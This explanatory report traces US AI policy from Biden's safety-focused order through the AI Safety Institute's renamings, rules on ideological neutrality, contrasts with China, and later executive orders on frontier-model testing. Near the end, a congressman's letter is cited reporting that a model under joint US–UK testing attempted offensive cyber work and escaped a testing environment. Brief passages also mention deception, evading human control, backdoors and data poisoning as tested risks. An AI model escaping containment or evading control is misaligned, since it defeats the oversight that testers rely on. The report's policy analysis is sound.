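# The US turn from AI safety to AI security and rules on ideological neutrality

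## What did "AI safety" cover in Washington before 2025?

The United States government first built a broad policy on advanced artificial intelligence in 2023, under President Joe Biden, and "AI safety" became the usual name for its aim. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has replaced much of that policy. It has removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing body and shifted the body's work towards national security. Through Executive Order 14319, it has also told federal agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text and produce text in reply to requests.

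The administration says earlier officials and companies let political bias into AI in the name of safety, and it presents these changes as a correction. Critics say the government is itself bringing politics into AI by setting tests for what AI says, and some compare it with China's government, which regulates chatbots' political answers. Both arguments depend on what "safety" covered before 2025.

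### Safety, security and content rules

Before 2025, US officials used "AI safety" broadly to mean preventing harm from AI, whether through accident, misuse, unfair treatment or loss of human control. *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. The committee was a panel of executives, academics and advocates that advised the president.

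AI security is narrower than AI safety. It means protecting a country from AI-enabled attacks, weapons, espionage and foreign influence, and protecting AI systems themselves. For example, it covers the risk of an amateur using a model's step-by-step guidance to make a dangerous pathogen.

A content rule is any government rule about what an AI system may, must or must not say. The harm that officials want such a rule to prevent is the statement itself. For a Chinese regulator, that might be a chatbot's answer that departs from the official line on China's political system.

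These categories overlap. A model that helps someone develop a pathogen is a safety problem as well as a security problem, because safety includes misuse. A government ban on discriminatory text from AI models is both a safety measure and a content rule, and much of the later dispute is about that overlap.

### How a developer shapes a model's answers

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model picks up facts, style, opinions and blind spots from this text, so the choice of websites and books already biases its answers. At this stage the model can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its attempts, and adjusts it towards the answers that score well. The rating guidelines determine, for example, which requests the model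 refuses and whether it will take a side on abortion. Finally, the developer or a customer can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's question, such as to present several views on contested topics. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas changing the training data requires expensive retraining. Users usually don't see the training data, the rating guidelines or the system prompt.

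A developer that does nothing about politics in post-training still passes on to its model the balance of opinion in the training data and the preferences of its raters.

### What the Biden administration set up

The oldest part of the arrangement is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, published in January 2023, before Biden's order on AI. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Safety is one, and security, paired with resilience, is another. The other five are accuracy and dependability, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy protection, and fairness "with harmful bias managed".

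NIST's own use of "safe" was fairly narrow. A safe system, under defined conditions, does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Security meant keeping out unauthorised access and withstanding attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the training data. Bias had a separate heading, and NIST divided it by source:

- Systemic bias sits in datasets, in an organisation's practices and in the wider society.
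- Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples.
- Human-cognitive bias lies in how people read a system's output or fill in what it leaves out.

NIST stressed that each kind of bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. It also conceded that fairness is hard to define, because perceptions of it differ among cultures and may shift with the application. Elsewhere in the framework, it advised organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks. That advice concerned the makeup of teams rather than model outputs, but it put a politically charged phrase into a technical document.

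Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It draws on powers the president already has, and a later president can revoke it. The order set out eight principles (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The first was that AI had to be safe and secure. The others covered competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

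The order's heaviest duties fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and that perform very well, or easily could, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. He told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make these companies report their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own threshold, companies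 had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.

On discrimination, Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity, naming hiring, housing and healthcare. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had led to guidance on agencies' own use of AI in high-risk settings such as government benefits, and to a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems. These measures govern how institutions treat people when they use AI, not the opinions a chatbot expresses.

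The order could still have led to companies reporting to the government on what their models said. Its definition of red-teaming counted "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers might look for, and companies had to report results under whatever red-teaming guidance NIST went on to write. Before that guidance existed, the required results concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not a model's politics.

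Two days after Biden signed, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). Its main job was to evaluate the most advanced models. The department also wanted it to develop testing standards, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks and known harms. The law firm Akin Gump's summary of the planned work also listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination (*Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023).

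Even the institute's supporters had not settled how broad its work should be. In May 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee urged it to treat safety as an "expansive" field, running from bias and discrimination to weapons of mass destruction, and warned against focusing on one kind of risk at the expense of others. In support, the committee cited a survey in which 86% of generative AI evaluations examined what systems can do, rather than how people interact with them or how they affect society. It also described the evidence for catastrophic risks as largely speculative at the time.

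The institute's best-known achievement was a pair of agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Government and company researchers would work together on ways to measure capabilities and risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements alongside its British counterpart. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and the institute had no power to block a model's release.

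In practice, the institute's work leaned towards security before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 it set up and chaired a taskforce on national security testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health as the other founding members. The named areas for testing included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but not bias. The Trump administration extended work that Biden's officials had begun when it renamed the institute in 2025 and gave it a security mission.

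### The complaint that safety meant politics

Some conservative objections to Biden's order concerned executive power rather than bias. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden had claimed too much authority on his own and had spoiled a bipartisan effort in Congress. Defense One reported that the Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and to support development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Trump had already pledged at a rally in late 2023 to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. Elon Musk, who became one of Trump's advisers, warned of "woke AI" that reflects liberal biases. Fortune (2025) linked this concern to Trump's first AI order in January 2025.

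The argument behind the slogans starts with the fact that a model's answers depend on choices its developer makes. Biden acknowledged this in his order, writing that AI reflects the principles of the people who build it. To manage "harmful bias", someone has to decide which differences between groups are unfair, and Americans disagree about that along party lines. The federal government had published guidance on harmful bias, had tied its AI policy to an earlier executive order on racial equity, and wanted its guidelines to become industry standards. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington might therefore build one party's idea of fairness into a product that millions of people consult, and do so in the name of "safety", which few people would think to oppose.

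The best-known example came from Google, which added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot early in February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing pictures that gave historical figures the wrong race. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the feature after critics including Musk called the company "woke".

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that users around the world who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would not get only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.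 Raghavan called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

The episode is good evidence for part of the complaint. A developer adjusted a model in the name of fairness, the adjustment made the output false, and the public found out only because the errors were easy to see. A similar tilt in a written answer about tax or policing would be much harder to spot. But the episode is weak evidence that the government was responsible, because Raghavan gave product reasons for the tuning and mentioned no official request, NIST's framework was voluntary, and nothing in Biden's order told companies whom to depict. The complaint is stronger against AI companies than against the government, although the two were easy to conflate in a campaign.

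Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the federal code.

### *Anquan* and the contrast with China

Before 2025, people who compared the US and China usually said that US officials worried about dangerous capabilities and unfair treatment, while Chinese officials also worried about political content. The difference begins with vocabulary, since the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points this out in a translator's note to its English version of a draft Chinese standard for generative AI. The scholar Jonna Nyman says the word can also mean "stable", and argues that this blurring of meanings affects how people in China understand and negotiate security.

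The Communist Party also uses the word in a particular sense. Hellström's *Security*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political terms, explains that *guojia anquan*, "state security" or "national security", refers to consolidating the Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. It covers political security, cultural security and social stability as well as military matters. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* can therefore mean a chatbot that leaks personal data, a stolen model, or an essay that questions the Party's right to govern.

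A Chinese standard for generative AI from early 2024 lists more than 30 risks. Introducing its translation, CSET noted that some, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are familiar internationally, while others concern answers about China's political system and history. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that testing for such risks protects ordinary users but puts the regime's political security first.

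The US and Chinese governments knew that they meant different things by "risk" and "safety". When their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first high-level talks on AI, the agenda included how each country defines the two terms, according to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*. The meeting did little to bring the two sides closer. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reports that, in the separate summaries that followed, US officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials protested against American restrictions.

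By the end of 2024, officials in both Washington and Beijing counted discrimination, biological and cyber misuse, and loss of human control among the risks of AI. The newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reviewing that year, described two documents from the same Chinese standards committee. The first, from February, dealt with discriminatory content and breaches of "core socialist values", the official list of political and social values that public chatbots must uphold. The second, from September, discussed biological and cyber misuse and loss of human control, the same dangers that appeared in Biden's definition of a dual-use model. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, likewise found that such concerns were becoming a higher priority in Beijing, though they were still tied to geopolitical competition. Chinese regulators had also included chatbots' answers about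 the country's political system and history in a safety standard, and Biden's order had no comparable provision.

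## What became of the US AI Safety Institute?

Trump left the AI Safety Institute in place when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it went on testing models under two new names and with a changed list of tasks. A month after the revocation, Fortune (2025) wrongly judged the institute "effectively done for", after Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, its parent agency.

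### The research agreement of March 2025

The first reported change to the institute's work concerned outside researchers. Organisations that join its research consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement with the government. In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised version, as Wired first reported. Smith (2025), summarising Wired's report, writes that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged members to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs. The Australian trade magazine B&T, also drawing on Wired, adds that the earlier text had named biases related to gender, race, age and wealth inequality, and that NIST had cut a reference to tools for tracking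 misinformation.

Accounts differ on how far the instruction went. Biometric Update, a news site on identity technology, reported that NIST told partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith and B&T describe a narrower change, to a list of expected skills. By their account, consortium members could still study unfair treatment, but the government no longer asked them to.

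The new priority came from an executive order Trump issued in late January, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive was reaching government scientists and their partners, and raising questions about how Republican priorities might affect the way NIST studies powerful models.

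Smith called the change short-sighted and argued that bias in AI is a scientific matter rather than an ideological one. A defender of the administration could answer that the old agreement was also selective, since it listed gender, race, age and wealth but apparently not political opinion. That reply has some merit, but it is a better argument for adding political slant to the list than for dropping the rest. The agreement covered only joint research, so it didn't require any company to change a product. Trump applied the same idea of ideological neutrality to federal purchases that July.

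### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. His reason, given in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards.

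Lutnick gave no example to support that complaint, which is hard to match to the institute's record. The institute had written no regulations and could not block a model's release, and national security was the part of its work that Lutnick meant to keep. The nearest thing to "censorship" may be the reference to misinformation tools, but NIST had already removed that reference in March. Lutnick may also have meant Biden's wider policy, in line with Trump's 2023 pledge to stop the use of AI to censor Americans.

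The department then listed six tasks. On testing, it told the Center to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by giving a model flawed software and checking whether it writes a working attack. The tie to national security excluded discrimination, even though researchers can demonstrate that too, for example by giving a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. The words "such as" left room for dangers the department did not name, including loss of human control.

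Two of the Center's tasks dealt wholly or partly with foreign AI. One was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and track how widely foreign models are adopted. The other was to look for weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to control or misuse a system), and for "malign foreign influence" arising from their use. That phrase is the only part of the task list that clearly covers the content of a model's output. The Center later tested Chinese models for political content.

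The department also wanted the Center to defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. The institute had a different emphasis under Biden. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, described a vision based on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. The institute was also talking to allied countries about letting companies compete on equal terms.

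| Area of work | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | The Center, from June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Evaluate the most advanced models for a broad range of risks | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security | Kept, narrowed |
| Company agreements | Voluntary access to models before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
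| Guidance and standards | Develop testing standards | Develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, with more weight on security |
| Work across government | Chair a taskforce on national security testing | Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Discrimination | Help reduce algorithmic discrimination | No mention | Dropped |
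| AI-generated content | Find ways to authenticate it | No mention | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Assess adversaries' models, their adoption, backdoors and influence | Added |
| Other countries' rules | Work with allied governments and institutes | Resist foreign regulation of US technology and seek US dominance of standards | Added, in place of the cooperative aim |

The six tasks also omit ideological bias, which NIST had made a research priority three months earlier. The Center's published role was therefore more narrowly focused on security than the March agreement had suggested.

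Britain narrowed its own institute's work at about the same time. In early 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press. So a government could narrow its testing to security without sharing Trump's complaint about censorship. The commentary criticizes the American change more harshly, as an attempt to make other countries follow US wishes, but acknowledges that the old institute had also served American dominance.

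### What carried on

On 5 May 2026 the Center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, but the Center had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

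Developers often give the Center versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the knowledge to make them, and a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell what an attacker would get by bypassing it. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" on Lutnick's list.

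Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails. It was less of a change for the Center. Axios noted that the Center had published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and had kept testing models after its renaming, even though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

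Government specialists take part in this work through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that the institute set up under Biden. Its first members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and NIST reports that by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models, has similar origins. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing systems, released it on 28 October 2026 under a research partnership that Scale and the institute had announced in February 2025, before the institute's first renaming. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, traced the idea to the company's contact with the original institute. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Fenkell also said the government had chosen chemistry as the first subject.

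Earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 realistic questions, on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps the data private because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test and then score higher than they should.

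Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. They often rated the seriousness of a question differently than the experts did. They also tended to answer even after recognising that a question could have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

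These results are better evidence about the models' safeguards than about the danger the models pose. Accuracy on a set of questions is only a rough guide to what a beginner could do with a model's help, and half-right instructions may be little use to someone who can't tell which parts are right. Scale also has a commercial interest in the subject, and Fenkell offered to build similar tests in any other field the government cares about. Still, the project gave officials a new way to examine a risk that both administrations had listed.

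### Leaders, money and a bill in Congress

The Center's leadership became unstable while its testing grew. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then dropped Burns within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, the department decided to go in another direction while Burns was still being onboarded. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing The Hill, reports that the White House pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic.

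The two accounts are compatible, since the official gave no reason for the change of direction. The second account fits the politics at the time, as the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July without giving a reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls it abrupt, while PYMNTS, again citing The Hill, reports that Fall's post was always temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the Center's acting director while continuing to lead NIST. The Center still had no permanent leader in early November.

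The Center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI, whose models the Center tests, has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress presented spending on NIST and the Center as a way to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan.

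A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the Center in law. The Center currently exists by decision of the executive branch, which can rename, redirect or close it. If Congress passed the bill, only Congress could abolish the Center. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and change the Center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

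Obernolte considered $20 million "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the Center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman promised to work on the funding, and Obernolte indicated that the bill was not ready for a vote of the full House. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

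### The end of published evaluations

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the Center to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials described the instruction as a pause while agencies carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June, and they expected the Center to keep testing models internally.

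In that order Trump called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. He also ordered a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, to be built by the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

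According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what the Center already did. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also describes a clash at a higher level, between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed public report on such a model's abilities might guide an attacker. That is a clear security reason not to publish, but it is much weaker for Chinese models that anyone can download, because the Center's reports on those models had served as warnings to possible users.

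Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, relied on that point in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. He backed a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let the Center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd credited the Center with exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models and argued that published findings help every researcher and company that tests AI.

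In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the Center's lack of a permanent director and the missing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). He also cited joint tests by the Center and its British counterpart in which a model attempted offensive cyber work (Khanna, 2026). He wrote that the same model escaped from a testing environment that month.

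The Center had still not resumed publishing when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November. DualChem had come out in the meantime, but Scale published it.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office also declined to give Protect Democracy Project key documents about the new testing framework. The nonprofit had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September.

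### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The second renaming, unlike the first, came from a change in the government's term for AI. On 29 September 2026, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" in official use. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their documents and communications. The companies signed a separate accord on safety the same day. By late October the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

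Lutnick had attached a new list of tasks to the first renaming, while the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the September order as a change of term. Agencies applied it quickly but unevenly. NIST updated its general web page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the signing. The page has the new title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. On the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, "SI Education" now covers lessons for schoolchildren, and a July 2025 order on technology exports appears under "The American SI Stack".

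Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that renamed its own AI programme in November, makes a serious argument for the new term. He points out that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters. In his *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, "Super Intelligence" means persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects and may soon do so in every field of thought. That distinction is useful, but it is lost when officials put "SI" wherever they used to write "AI", because the new term then covers spam filters too.

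### A line to the White House

Early in October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal AI policy and dealing with industry and public groups. About a month later, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the Center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the Center.

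Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down the Center's findings, perhaps to suit the technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts make policy on such powerful technology. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But before the informal arrangement became public, White House officials had already helped stop the Center's publications and had reportedly removed a director. Without published reports, people outside the government would also find it hard to notice if findings changed.

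Others expect the Center to gain prominence, and perhaps more money, from being closer to the president. They can point out that the White House's announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, did not name the Center among the agencies developing it, and that the June order had given classified cyber testing to others. An office with $10 million and an acting director may have little influence without a backer in the White House, but an informal arrangement does not guarantee it money or a say in decisions.

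## Which AI risks does the US government still act on?

The testing body carries out only part of federal policy on AI risk. Trump set the rest through executive orders, an action plan, a memorandum for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and an agreement with six companies. Early in 2025 his officials talked mostly about AI's opportunities, but by autumn 2026 they were writing guidance for companies whose AI systems might take serious actions nobody had asked for.

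### Opportunity first

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the source of NIST's new priority on ideological bias. The order made it US policy to strengthen American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and have agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order did not name any risks for agencies to test for.

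The White House budget office had 60 days to revise Biden's memos on how agencies use and buy AI. Its new memo on use, M-25-21 of April 2025, kept many of the old precautions. It covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and make sure that people can step in. But the budget office dropped Biden's explicit demand that agencies look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it.

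The best-known statement of the new policy is Vice President JD Vance's speech at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but thought governments should concentrate on AI's opportunities. He argued that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. He focused on the dangers of excessive regulation, ideological bias, and authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

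### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, together with three executive orders, including one on ideological neutrality in federal purchases. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 policy directives in the Plan. Most are about building AI faster and selling it abroad, but the Plan gives some risks more weight than Vance's speech suggested it would.

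On cyber risk, it calls for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI-related threats, and for federal plans on how to respond when an AI system fails or is attacked. NIST took up the response planning. According to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and the resulting report, published that November, covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

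The biological proposals are the firmest. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order custom DNA or RNA from a commercial supplier, so screening orders is a good way to stop them, whether or not an AI model helped with the design. The Plan would require every research institution with federal funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and customers. It also calls for enforcement and says that institutions' own assurances are not enough. The rule would therefore be binding, but it would apply to laboratories and their suppliers rather than to AI developers.

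The Plan also concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with the Center and the National Science Foundation, on three technical problems:

- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it arrives at an answer.
- Control means keeping a model within set limits even if it tries to get round them.
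- Robustness means that a model keeps working properly when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI work on these same problems. The Plan gives a more practical reason for working on them, which is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It treats control as a matter of reliability and doesn't discuss AI escaping human control as a danger in its own right. The difference may not matter much for funding, since the same research serves both purposes, but it matters more for regulation, because a buyer can solve a reliability problem by not buying the model.

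### NIST's unfinished revision

Under the Plan, NIST was to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. More than a year later, in August 2026, the web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still had the original text, including a warning that AI systems without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". A notice above the text repeated the instruction and described a revised version as in progress.

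NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, still listed a July 2024 companion guide to generative AI. That guide treats harmful bias, environmental impact and the integrity of information as separate risks. NIST has been rewriting the framework but has also continued to build on it. In April 2026 it announced that it would add another companion, for operators of critical infrastructure.

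The administration defends the deletions on free speech grounds. In an order issued on his first day back in office, Trump accused Biden's government of suppressing lawful speech under the pretext of fighting misinformation. By that reasoning, if officials can't be trusted to decide what is false, a federal guide shouldn't encourage companies to do it for them. The argument is weaker for the other two subjects, AI's energy use and workforce diversity, because guidance on them restricts nobody's speech. The practical effect of any deletion is hard to predict, because the framework is voluntary and companies can keep using the 2023 version.

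### Executive Order 14409

The most detailed federal policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government and private computer systems, including those of rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The part on frontier models, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works as follows:

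1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
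4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Press reports often simplify the third step. Newsday (2026) describes vetting for up to a month before public release. In the order, the 30 days run back from an earlier date, the release to trusted partners, so the government might see a model well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the terms.

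Only cyber capability makes a model "covered". A model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon or tended to deceive its users would fall outside the scheme if it was mediocre at hacking. Biden's order covered all three dangers and set an initial reporting threshold based on computing power. Such a threshold is crude and can miss a small, very capable model, but a company knows before training whether it applies. The new threshold is based on the capability that worries officials, but the test is classified, so outsiders can't tell which models have crossed the threshold or whether it is set sensibly.

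The Commerce Department has a lesser role, even though the Center has experience testing models before release. Officials building the scheme must consult the department but don't report to it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

Trump's order makes all of this voluntary for developers. They do not have to ask whether a model is covered, hand it over, delay its release or fix anything the government finds. The order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

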